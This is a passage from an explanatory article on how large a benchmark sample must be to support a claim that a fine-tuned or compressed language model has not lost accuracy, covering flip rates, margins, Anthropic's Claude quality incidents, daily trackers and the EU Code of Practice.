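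Singh could not assess five claims numerically. The paper that introduced the 8-bit compression method LLM.int8() and a Meta blog post on compressed Llama models presented their main evidence as charts without usable numbers. Two documents from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gave no score for the original model. The fifth, in the paper that introduced AWQ, concerned image captions, which receive graded scores that don't fit a calculation based on right and wrong answers.

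For the other 11 claims, Singh compared the number of items tested with the number needed for a 2-point margin. No source reported a flip rate, so Singh estimated one from the survey. Ten of the 11 evaluations were large enough, and would have been for a 1-point margin too. Four of them used about 42,700 items each.

Of the eleven evaluations, only the one in the GPTQ paper used too few items, with 1,838 against an estimated requirement of 2,010. Singh treats this shortfall as uncertain because a slightly lower flip rate would bring the requirement below 1,838. But correcting Singh's count for an equivalence test raises the requirement to about 2,780 items, and the GPTQ evaluation would then fall short even at the lower-quartile flip rate. The other ten would still have enough items.

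Most of these developers therefore ran plenty of items but left out a margin and the records others would need to check the result. This is less informative about small subsets than it might seem, because the two smallest evaluations, with 250 and about 728 items, were both among the five that Singh couldn't assess.

Sixteen claims are too few to estimate how common these omissions are. Two separate language-model sessions extracted the details from each source, and Singh, working alone, resolved their disagreements. No second person checked the classifications. The search for set phrases also missed claims that developers only implied by presenting scores. Six model cards from one publisher presented the same kind of evidence, but only three stated in prose how much of the original's score the compressed model had kept. Two put the scores side by side without comment, and one gave the comparison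 only in a table.

Singh's headline count of evaluations judged too small went from one to five, then to four, which stayed public for ten days, and finally back to one. The higher counts came from treating the largest change a source reported as its margin. This penalised good results, because a developer who measured a drop of 0.2 points would have needed enough items to establish parity within 0.2 points. Singh withdrew that analysis and explained the error. The audit doesn't find any of the claims false, and Singh considers several very probably correct.

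### Faults that reached Claude's users

A company can make a deployed model worse without retraining or compressing it, because the model's answers also depend on the hardware, the software that chooses each token, and the instructions the company adds to users' requests. Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of such faults in Claude, its family of models.

Three infrastructure faults intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware and offers it through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's, so a fault could affect only some users. One fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

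Anthropic said its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also acknowledged relying too much on noisy evaluations. A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from average accuracy. If the fault lowered accuracy by 20 points on 16% of requests, overall accuracy would fall by 3.2 points. With a flip rate of 13%, a one-sided paired test on 100 random items would detect that drop only about one time in five.

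When a test is run also affects whether it detects degradation. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes an Anthropic notice about an August 2025 episode in which an update to the software that runs the models degraded some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. Testing the model before the update could not have revealed the problem, and a daily test would have run only two or three times while it lasted.

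In April 2026, Anthropic described three more harmful changes, this time to its coding agent, Claude Code. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Dates in effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce long delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the removal on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful |
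| An instruction to keep responses short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic made the first change knowing that its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. It judged the loss acceptable, but many users disagreed. Even when a test measures a drop accurately, a developer can make a bad decision if it tolerates a larger drop than its users would.

The second change introduced a bug that affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A coding benchmark that runs each task without such a pause would never trigger it, however many tasks the benchmark had. Anthropic did not catch the bug through code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Once engineers were looking for the cause, they took more than a week to find and confirm it.

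The third change comes closest to a failed parity check. Anthropic tested the new instruction for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it had chosen. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction immediately.

Anthropic does not report how many tasks either set of evaluations contained, so it is unclear whether the original tests were too small or covered the wrong abilities. If the two versions gave different results on 20% of tasks, detecting a 3-point drop 80% of the time would take about 1,400 tasks. The 3% figure may also be partly due to chance, since a team that runs many evaluations will tend to find an apparent drop in one of them. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but only slightly if both attempted the same tasks.

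Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release changes more gradually if they might reduce intelligence. It says users' reports allowed it to find and fix the faults.

### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Users' complaints are difficult to interpret. Anthropic began investigating them in early March but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. By 16 April, complaints were common enough for a news story, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), which quoted a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who no longer trusted Claude with complex engineering. Anthropic had already fixed two of the three problems, and it introduced the third that day.

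People also report changes that haven't happened. In a January 2026 discussion on Hacker News, reproduced on frontpage, a developer of another AI product described announcing fixes before they had reached users, who immediately wrote in to praise the improvement. Complaints can be wrong in the same way, so a company that withdrew every change users complained about would withdraw some harmless ones.

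The known incidents can't show how often small tests miss real damage. Calculating that rate would require a record of every change that passed a small test, and a much larger test of each one. The public record contains mainly failures that users noticed and the company then confirmed. It doesn't include a 2-point drop that nobody noticed, or a harmful change that a small test caught before release. Anthropic's openness also makes its service look less reliable than those of companies that publish less.

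### Daily trackers

A tracker that tests a service on a fixed schedule avoids part of this problem because it keeps a record whether or not anyone complains. MarginLab's public tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software-engineering problems. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the faults of September 2025 prompted the project. The tracker always uses the latest version of Claude Code, so it measures the whole product users receive and can't separate changes in the model from changes in the software around it.

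*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's thresholds for a significant change, shown in the second column below. Random error hides a drop exactly the size of the threshold about half the time, so the drop a test can reliably detect is larger. The other columns show the drops a tracker would detect about 80% of the time, assuming a 54% pass rate and a fresh random sample of tasks each day.

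| Tasks run | Tracker's threshold | Detectable drop if the earlier pass rate is known exactly | Detectable drop if it comes from an equal number of earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | 20 points | 28 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | 7.5 points | 11 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |

One day's run could reveal a breakdown but not a loss that a release note might call negligible. Even the effect of switching to a new model can be hard to detect in daily results. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports average pass rates of about 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. That 11-point improvement is below the threshold for a single day. Four weeks of runs would show it clearly but might still miss a 3-point drop.

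In late January 2026, the MarginLab tracker reported a statistically significant drop of about 4 points over the past month. A commenter on frontpage objected that the tracker seemed to allow for random error in only one of the two periods it compared. Allowing for error in both would raise the four-week significance threshold from 2.3 to about 3.7 points, just below the reported drop. The tracker may also have had less than a month of data, because its chart started on 8 January. If it had split three weeks of results into two equal periods, the threshold would have been about 6 points.

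An Anthropic engineer replied in the same discussion that the company had found a fault in Claude Code, introduced on 26 January and removed on 28 January. This fault probably doesn't explain the monthly figure, because a three-day fault would have to cut the pass rate by about 40 points each day to lower a 30-day average by 4 points. The engineer said that Anthropic already had internal tests for degradation and had added some to catch this fault.

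Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A tracker that tests for a change every day at the 5% level will report about 18 changes a year in a service that hasn't changed, and about half will look like drops. A co-creator of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the scores, which would take 30 to 60 times as many runs as the tracker makes now.

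More runs help less if they repeat the same tasks. If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, it may detect smaller drops on those tasks than the table shows, but a month of results still covers only 50 tasks. A fault that affects other kinds of work could go unnoticed for as long as the tracker runs.

Some of the tracker's tasks may also be broken. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and its automated review flagged 200 of them (27.4%) as broken. MarginLab chose its subset mainly to avoid tasks that models might have seen in training, so the proportion of broken tasks in its tracker could be higher or lower. If a quarter of the tracker's tasks rejected every correct solution, the agent would fail them both before and after a degradation, and a 10-point drop on the remaining tasks would appear as a 7.5-point drop overall.

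## Designs and sample sizes that would justify the claim

Suppose the customer-support team wants to release its fine-tuned model with a claim about general knowledge that a sceptical customer could check. The team will need far more than 100 questions, and it will have to make several decisions before it sees any scores. A plan might look like this.

1. State the claim. On general-knowledge questions like those in MMLU, with the prompt and settings customers will get, the fine-tuned model's accuracy is less than 2 points below the original's.
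2. Write down why 2 points is the margin.
3. Run both versions on 300 random items as a pilot and count the flips. Say there are 36, or 12%.
4. Choose between non-inferiority and equivalence. This release note needs only non-inferiority.
5. Draw 2,500 new items at random within subjects, taking about 18% of each of MMLU's 57 subjects.
6. Run both versions on those items under the same conditions.
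7. Report the largest drop that the results don't rule out, whether or not it is inside the margin.

The results must be able to contradict the claim. Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary measure before the experiment and reporting any secondary measures even if they turn out badly. Otherwise, a team that tests ten abilities can base its release note on whichever one didn't decline.

The wording of the claim also determines what the team has to sample. The plan above covers one fine-tuned model. To claim that the fine-tuning recipe is harmless, the team would need to test models from several training runs, just as it would need to test several compressed copies to make a claim about a compression method.

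### Fixing the margin

The choice of margin alone can determine whether two set-ups count as equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring by language models, compared 15 pairs of set-ups with 530 dialogues in each set-up. Only three pairs were equivalent within 5 points, but all 15 were equivalent within 10. A reader told only that two set-ups were "equivalent" would not know which margin applied.

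Some researchers choose the margin partly to fit their budget, much as in the rule from Lakens discussed earlier. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations to compare ratings of exam questions, partly because 0.1 would have needed impractically large samples. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations would be very loose for benchmark accuracy, since it equals 9 percentage points for a model that gets 72% of items right.

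An equivalence margin can also be as large as an effect the same study is looking for. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested for equivalence within 5 points, which was also its threshold for one such effect. The paper acknowledges that its equivalence result is therefore compatible with an effect of that size.

A better approach is to base the margin on how the measurement will be used, as one hospital study did. Staff discard the first few millilitres before taking blood from a catheter, and *Assessment of minimum discard volume for central venous catheter sampling* examined whether they could discard less without distorting measurements of busulfan, a chemotherapy drug. Doctors use these measurements to set each child's dose, so the researchers fixed the margin in advance at 6% of the drug exposure measured in a pilot, or about 51 units. In the pilot, measurements taken after smaller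 discards had differed from those taken after the standard discard by 138 to 220 units on average. A wider margin would have been much easier to meet but hard to justify to a doctor setting a dose.

The customer-support team could reason in the same way from the consequences of wrong answers. If customers ask 10,000 general questions a month, a 2-point drop means about 200 more wrong answers. The people who have to deal with those answers can probably judge whether that is acceptable better than the people who did the fine-tuning.

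Small permitted drops can also add up. Suppose the team releases five updates in a row, each of which really loses 1 point and passes a test with a 2-point margin against the version before it. The fifth update is 5 points worse than the original, although every release note was correct. Comparing each update with the original as well would reveal the total drop.

### How many items to run

The sample sizes in the table come from the two formulas derived earlier. Each sample size gives an 80% chance of passing if the change made no difference on average.

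| Margin | Non-inferiority, 5% flips | Non-inferiority, 12% flips | Non-inferiority, 20% flips | Equivalence, 5% flips | Equivalence, 12% flips | Equivalence, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,092 | 7,420 | 12,366 | 4,282 | 10,277 | 17,128 |
| 2 points | 773 | 1,855 | 3,092 | 1,071 | 2,570 | 4,282 |
| 3 points | 344 | 825 | 1,374 | 476 | 1,142 | 1,904 |
| 5 points | 124 | 297 | 495 | 172 | 412 | 686 |
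| 10 points | 31 | 75 | 124 | 43 | 103 | 172 |

The smallest counts are only rough, since a sample of 31 items with a 5% flip rate would contain just one or two flips.

The formula can also be solved for the margin that a fixed number of items can support. With 100 random items and an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, the margin has to be about 5.6 points at a 5% flip rate, 8.6 points at 12% and 11.1 points at 20%.

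Kotawala tested a similar formula, for the sample size needed to detect a difference, on real leaderboard data. For each of three pairs of models that were 6 to 10 points apart, Kotawala drew 1,000 random subsamples of the calculated size and ran McNemar's test on each. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of subsamples, against a target power of 80%.

The flip rate is usually the least certain input, and accuracy alone barely narrows it down. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits on the equivalent rate for two medical tests applied to the same patients. For models with accuracies of 72% and 71%, those limits are 1% and 41%. The upper limit is the rate for two models whose successes are unrelated.

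A pilot gives a much better estimate of the flip rate, though it needs to be reasonably large. If 36 of 300 items flip, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 16%, and the team needs about 2,500 items to cover the upper end of that range. If 12 of 100 items flip, the range is 7% to 20%, and the number of items needed ranges from about 1,100 to 3,100.

The team can include the pilot items in the main test if its software reports only the total number of flips, without splitting them into gains and losses. The total is enough to set the sample size and doesn't indicate whether the model is passing. Adjusting the sample size this way normally has little effect on the error rate. If the team has already seen the two scores, it is safer to draw new items for the main test, as in the plan above.

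Teams without a pilot can start with Singh's counts, which are based on flip rates from public records of compressed models. The table shows the counts for a 2-point margin. The equivalence column includes the correction explained earlier, which raises Singh's published counts by about 39%.

| Benchmark | Items available | Median flip rate | Non-inferiority | Equivalence | Non-inferiority at the upper-quartile flip rate |
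|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 4,005 |
| GPQA | 448 | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 1,035 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 3,068 |

Singh advises using the median for a typical case and the upper quartile for a cautious one. These rates come from compressed models, so a team that has fine-tuned a model should replace them with its own rates as soon as it can.

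GPQA's main set is too small to support a 2-point claim about scientific ability in general, even though its flip rate is low. With all 448 items, a harmless change would pass a 2-point non-inferiority test about 61% of the time, and the margin would have to be 2.6 points to raise that to 80%. The sample in the compression experiments described earlier is still too small, because its 1,192 GPQA items are the total from three overlapping versions of the benchmark, the largest of which has 546 questions. GSM8K has enough items to test non-inferiority at its median flip rate, but not equivalence.

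If the team expects fine-tuning to lower the model's general knowledge score by half a point, it needs about 3,300 items at a 12% flip rate for an 80% chance of passing a test that rules out a 2-point drop.

### Drawing and running the items

Drawing the same fraction of items from every subject gives the sample the same mix of subjects as MMLU. If the team wants at least 50 items in every subject, it can oversample the small subjects, but it then has to weight the results to restore the original mix.

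The calculation changes if the team wants to generalise to subjects that aren't in the benchmark. Kotawala measured how strongly score differences between neighbouring models clustered by subject in MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects. The correlation within subjects was typically 0.001, but 0.036 for one pair of models. With 1,855 items spread evenly over the 14 subjects, those correlations would multiply the variance by 1.13 and 5.7. At the higher correlation, adding questions from the same 14 subjects would do little to reduce the variance. Limiting the claim to the benchmark's subjects avoids this inflation.

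Both versions have to answer the same items under the same conditions. Krishnamachari warns against running all baseline trials in the morning and all new ones in the afternoon, since the load on a shared machine may change in between. Mixing the two versions' trials in random order prevents such changes from looking like an effect of the fine-tuning.

The team also needs to store the answers with an item number in each record, which is enough to match them by item. *The Deterministic Horizon* had results on 5,000 problems per condition but had not linked them across conditions, so it based its equivalence test on the average scores of three runs, which differed only through randomness on the server. The paper calls the result "suggestive" and notes that a paired test would have been stronger and needed no extra model calls.

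### Reporting the bound

If the 2,500 items produce 155 losses and 140 gains, the net change is −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.69 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives −1.73 points, so the model passes the 2-point test. The team can report that accuracy fell by 0.6 points and, with 95% confidence, by no more than 1.8 points.

That last number is the smallest margin the data support. It is worth publishing even when the model passes comfortably, because readers may have different margins. A customer who can tolerate a 3-point drop has good evidence that the model is acceptable, but one who can tolerate only a 1-point drop doesn't have enough evidence yet.

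The bound is equally useful when a model fails. If it had come out at 2.4 points, the team could still publish it, but couldn't retroactively set the margin at 2.5 points. Singh lists three honest options for a team without enough items: find more, adopt a wider margin and say so, or report the difference and its interval without claiming equivalence.

Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard, which the team could fill in as follows.

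| Line | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| The margin | 2 points, fixed before the test |
| The paired test at that margin | Passed, with drops above 1.8 points ruled out |
| The flip rate beside the net change | 11.8% flipped, with a net change of −0.6 points |
| The items run and the items required | 2,500 run, 1,855 required at the pilot's flip rate |
| The answers to each item | Released for both versions |

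Outsiders can use the last line to recalculate everything else. But they can't tell from the answers whether the items were a good choice, so the team should also publish how it drew the sample.

Singh demonstrates the reporting standard on the earlier GSM8K comparison between the GPTQ and AWQ versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Besides the two accuracies that a conventional report would give, Singh reports the flip rate, a 95% interval for the difference (−2.24 to +1.34 points), and the number of items needed for a 2-point claim, which is 2,730 compared with the 1,000 run. Singh doesn't say whether the two versions are equivalent. The equivalence test requires a 90% interval, which would end so close to the 2-point limit that the published figures aren't precise enough to show whether it stays within the limit.

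### Showing that the test can detect damage

A changed model can pass a test for degradation because it is undamaged or because the test can't detect the damage. Clinical non-inferiority trials require assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference. An evaluation team can check for it by running the same test on a positive control, a version of the model that the team has deliberately made worse. If the control also passes, the team shouldn't trust the changed model's pass.

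*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used a positive control to support a negative finding. The study altered the internal computations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their reports scored about 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an equivalence test put any advantage over chance below 0.0015.

Ferrara checked whether the questions and scoring could pick up a correct report by running the same procedure on a model fine-tuned to notice such changes. That model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. This made the negative result for the other models much more convincing, because it showed that the procedure could detect correct reports.

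The control for a parity test should be only moderately damaged, because almost any test would detect a model that produces gibberish. Suppose the customer-support team makes a control that is truly 4 points worse than the original, with a flip rate of 14%. A one-sided test on 1,855 items would almost certainly detect the drop, while a test on 100 items would detect it only about 28% of the time. The team can run the control on the full benchmark once to find its true drop, then reuse the control in later tests.

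The control model's damage should also resemble the damage the team is worried about. A heavily compressed model is a reasonable control for milder compression, but a poor one for unlearning, which may wipe out knowledge of one subject and leave the rest intact. A better control for unlearning would be a model trained to give wrong answers in a neighbouring subject, such as general microbiology if the model is meant to forget virology.

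The team could also create a control by changing some recorded answers from right to wrong. This takes little effort and checks the statistical code, but it can't reveal a bad prompt, a faulty answer filter or a benchmark that covers the wrong ability.

Each benchmark needs its own sample-size check, because detecting a drop on one benchmark doesn't show that the sample from another was large enough. In an early pilot, Singh found a significant 4.25-point drop for a compressed model on 400 MMLU items, but no significant difference in two comparisons on 200 GSM8K items. Detecting differences as small as those observed on GSM8K would have taken about 4,900 and 17,300 items.

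A benchmark can also be too hard to reveal a drop. Choi and colleagues excluded three models with overall accuracy below 3% from their comparison of English and Korean puzzles. Those models could hardly solve the directly translated puzzles in either language, scoring between 0.4% and 2.3%, so they would easily have met the 10-point margin.

### Ways to run fewer items

Running each item more than once reduces run-to-run noise. Suppose 20% of items flip between the original model and its fine-tuned copy, and 14% flip between two runs of the original. If the copy is equally noisy, only the remaining 6 points reflect lasting changes. Running each item four times on each version cuts the noise from 14 points to 3.5, and the number of items needed for a 2-point non-inferiority test from 3,092 to about 1,470.

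However, with repeated runs, each version has to produce about 5,870 answers instead of 3,092, so new items are a better use of compute as long as the benchmark has some left. Repeated runs help most on benchmarks such as GPQA, where a team can easily use every question. Predictions based on other models' answers help less, because a paired comparison on random items already gets most of the benefit of a method such as AIPW. Leaving out items that rarely flip saves answers only if the team is prepared to argue separately that the change caused no degradation on those items.

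Graded scores can reduce the number of items needed by far more. The team can record the probability the model gave to the right answer, or its logarithm, instead of only whether the model chose that answer. Singh notes that the same equivalence test works for any score with fixed limits if the variance of the score differences replaces the flip rate. Probabilities have such limits, but their logarithms have no lower limit, so a few extreme values can dominate their average. If fine-tuning typically shifts the probability of the right answer by 12 percentage points in either direction, the variance is 0.0144, compared with 0.12 for right-or-wrong scores at a 12% flip rate. A test with a margin of 2 percentage points of probability would then need only about 220 items.

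Graded scores measure a model's confidence, which can change differently from its accuracy. A model may become less confident in its right answers without getting any of them wrong, or it may start getting a few borderline questions wrong while its average confidence stays the same. Singh hasn't validated the extension to graded scores and warns that the published item counts don't apply to them. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities these scores require. For a developer's own models, graded scores seem well suited to giving early warning, with ordinary accuracy used for the final claim.

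Human ratings also need a margin in their own units, because there is no general way to convert rating points into percentage points of accuracy. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners used a five-point scale to rate two systems for adjusting sound, and the margin was 0.25 points. The average ratings differed by 0.115 points, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems were equivalent by that standard.

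A team may also try to save items by stopping as soon as the results look good enough. If it applies the ordinary test after every batch, a model that should fail gets many chances to pass by luck. "Anytime-valid" tests control the error rate however often the team checks the results. Kotawala found that such a test multiplied the number of items needed on MMLU-Pro by 2.15. For two models that were 1.88 points apart, a single planned test gave a *p*-value of about 0.00006, but the same data didn't meet the anytime-valid test's stricter standard.

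Planning just two looks requires far fewer items. At a 12% flip rate and a 2-point margin, the team could test after 1,178 items and again after 2,355, allowing a 2.5% error rate each time instead of 5% once. A harmless change would pass at the first look about half the time. The average number of items would be about 1,760, slightly below the 1,855 for a single test, but a run that needed the second look would use 27% more than the single test. This works only if the team fixes both looks in advance and doesn't add a third.

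Small subsets are useful as a first screen when there are many candidates. The team could run each candidate on 100 random items and reject any with at least six more losses than gains. With a 12% flip rate, this would wrongly reject about 6% of harmless candidates and catch about 91% of those with a true 10-point drop. About three-quarters of candidates with a true 3-point drop would pass, so passing the screen is no evidence of parity at a 2-point margin. The team would then run the full test on the remaining candidates, using new items. Since the screen can only reject candidates, it doesn't make a bad model more likely to pass the full test.

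### Several benchmarks and reused items

Developers usually report several benchmarks, and the right calculation depends on how they combine them. Suppose a team claims that accuracy fell by less than 2 points on each of six benchmarks. The model has to pass all six tests, so the team doesn't need a stricter error rate for each one. But if a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has only a 26% chance of passing all six. To raise that to 80%, the team would need about 3,550 items per benchmark at a 12% flip rate, almost twice the 1,855 needed for an 80% chance of passing a single test.

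If the team instead reports only the benchmarks on which the model passed, passing becomes easier. A model exactly at the margin on all six benchmarks has about a 26% chance of passing at least one. The team then needs a stricter threshold, or simply a rule that it reports every benchmark it runs.

A claim about the average over the six benchmarks needs fewer items, about 310 from each if all six have the same flip rate. An average can hide a large loss on one benchmark, so a team that uses it should choose it in advance and also publish the six separate results with their intervals.

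Reusing the same subset creates a similar problem over time. Suppose the team tries 20 fine-tuning settings, none of which changes accuracy on average, and compares them all on the same 300 items. At a 12% flip rate, each comparison has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best-looking setting would appear almost 4 points better than it really is. Because the comparisons share items, their errors are partly correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

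The final test therefore needs items that played no part in choosing the model. MMLU has enough for seven separate tests of 1,855 items. GSM8K has enough for only one test at its typical flip rate. Some benchmarks can produce new items on demand, including the puzzle benchmark by Choi and colleagues. They generated new puzzles for 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, and a reference model's accuracy stayed within the intended range in 20 and missed it by at most 7 points in the other four. New puzzles may therefore be slightly easier or harder than the old ones, so both versions of the model have to answer the new set, and the original's old score can't serve as the baseline.

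### Who decides how much loss is acceptable

Developers know the most about their change, but they also benefit from a generous margin. A business customer could write its own margin into a contract, and a regulator could set one for uses where errors are dangerous. If the developer publishes the bound and the individual answers, neither has to accept the developer's judgement.

The European Union has come close to regulating such comparisons. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an accepted reference model for a particular large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons. For example, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators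 for that risk or give them free access to the model after release.

To qualify, a model must meet three criteria. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's. There must be no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

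The benchmark criterion covers both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. All scores must be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Developers may ignore minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The benchmarks can be "light-weight", a term the chapter doesn't define, but they must be at least state of the art.

This is close to the reverse of a no-degradation claim. The customer-support team wants to rule out a large loss of capability, while a developer using this criterion has to rule out a gain. A drop in scores counts in the developer's favour, so the benchmark criterion can't show that a safety measure preserved useful abilities. It also can't show that safeguards still work. The third criterion covers safeguards, and it sets no required score.

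The Code requires developers to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but it specifies no numerical margin, minimum number of items or statistical test. Its glossary lists large enough samples and measurements of statistical power as examples of ways to show that an evaluation is sound, not as fixed requirements.

The safety margin seems to rightly put the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a new model and its reference tie on 100 random biology questions, with a 12% flip rate. The new model could still be up to 5.7 points better at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level. If uncertainty counts against the developer, that tie only weakly supports the exemption, and a larger test would help. But if a developer takes "within the margin of error" to mean it can ignore any difference the test can't distinguish from chance, a smaller test makes the exemption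 easier to get. The requirement for a wide safety margin supports the first reading, although the Code would be clearer if it specified how large an increase in scores is negligible.
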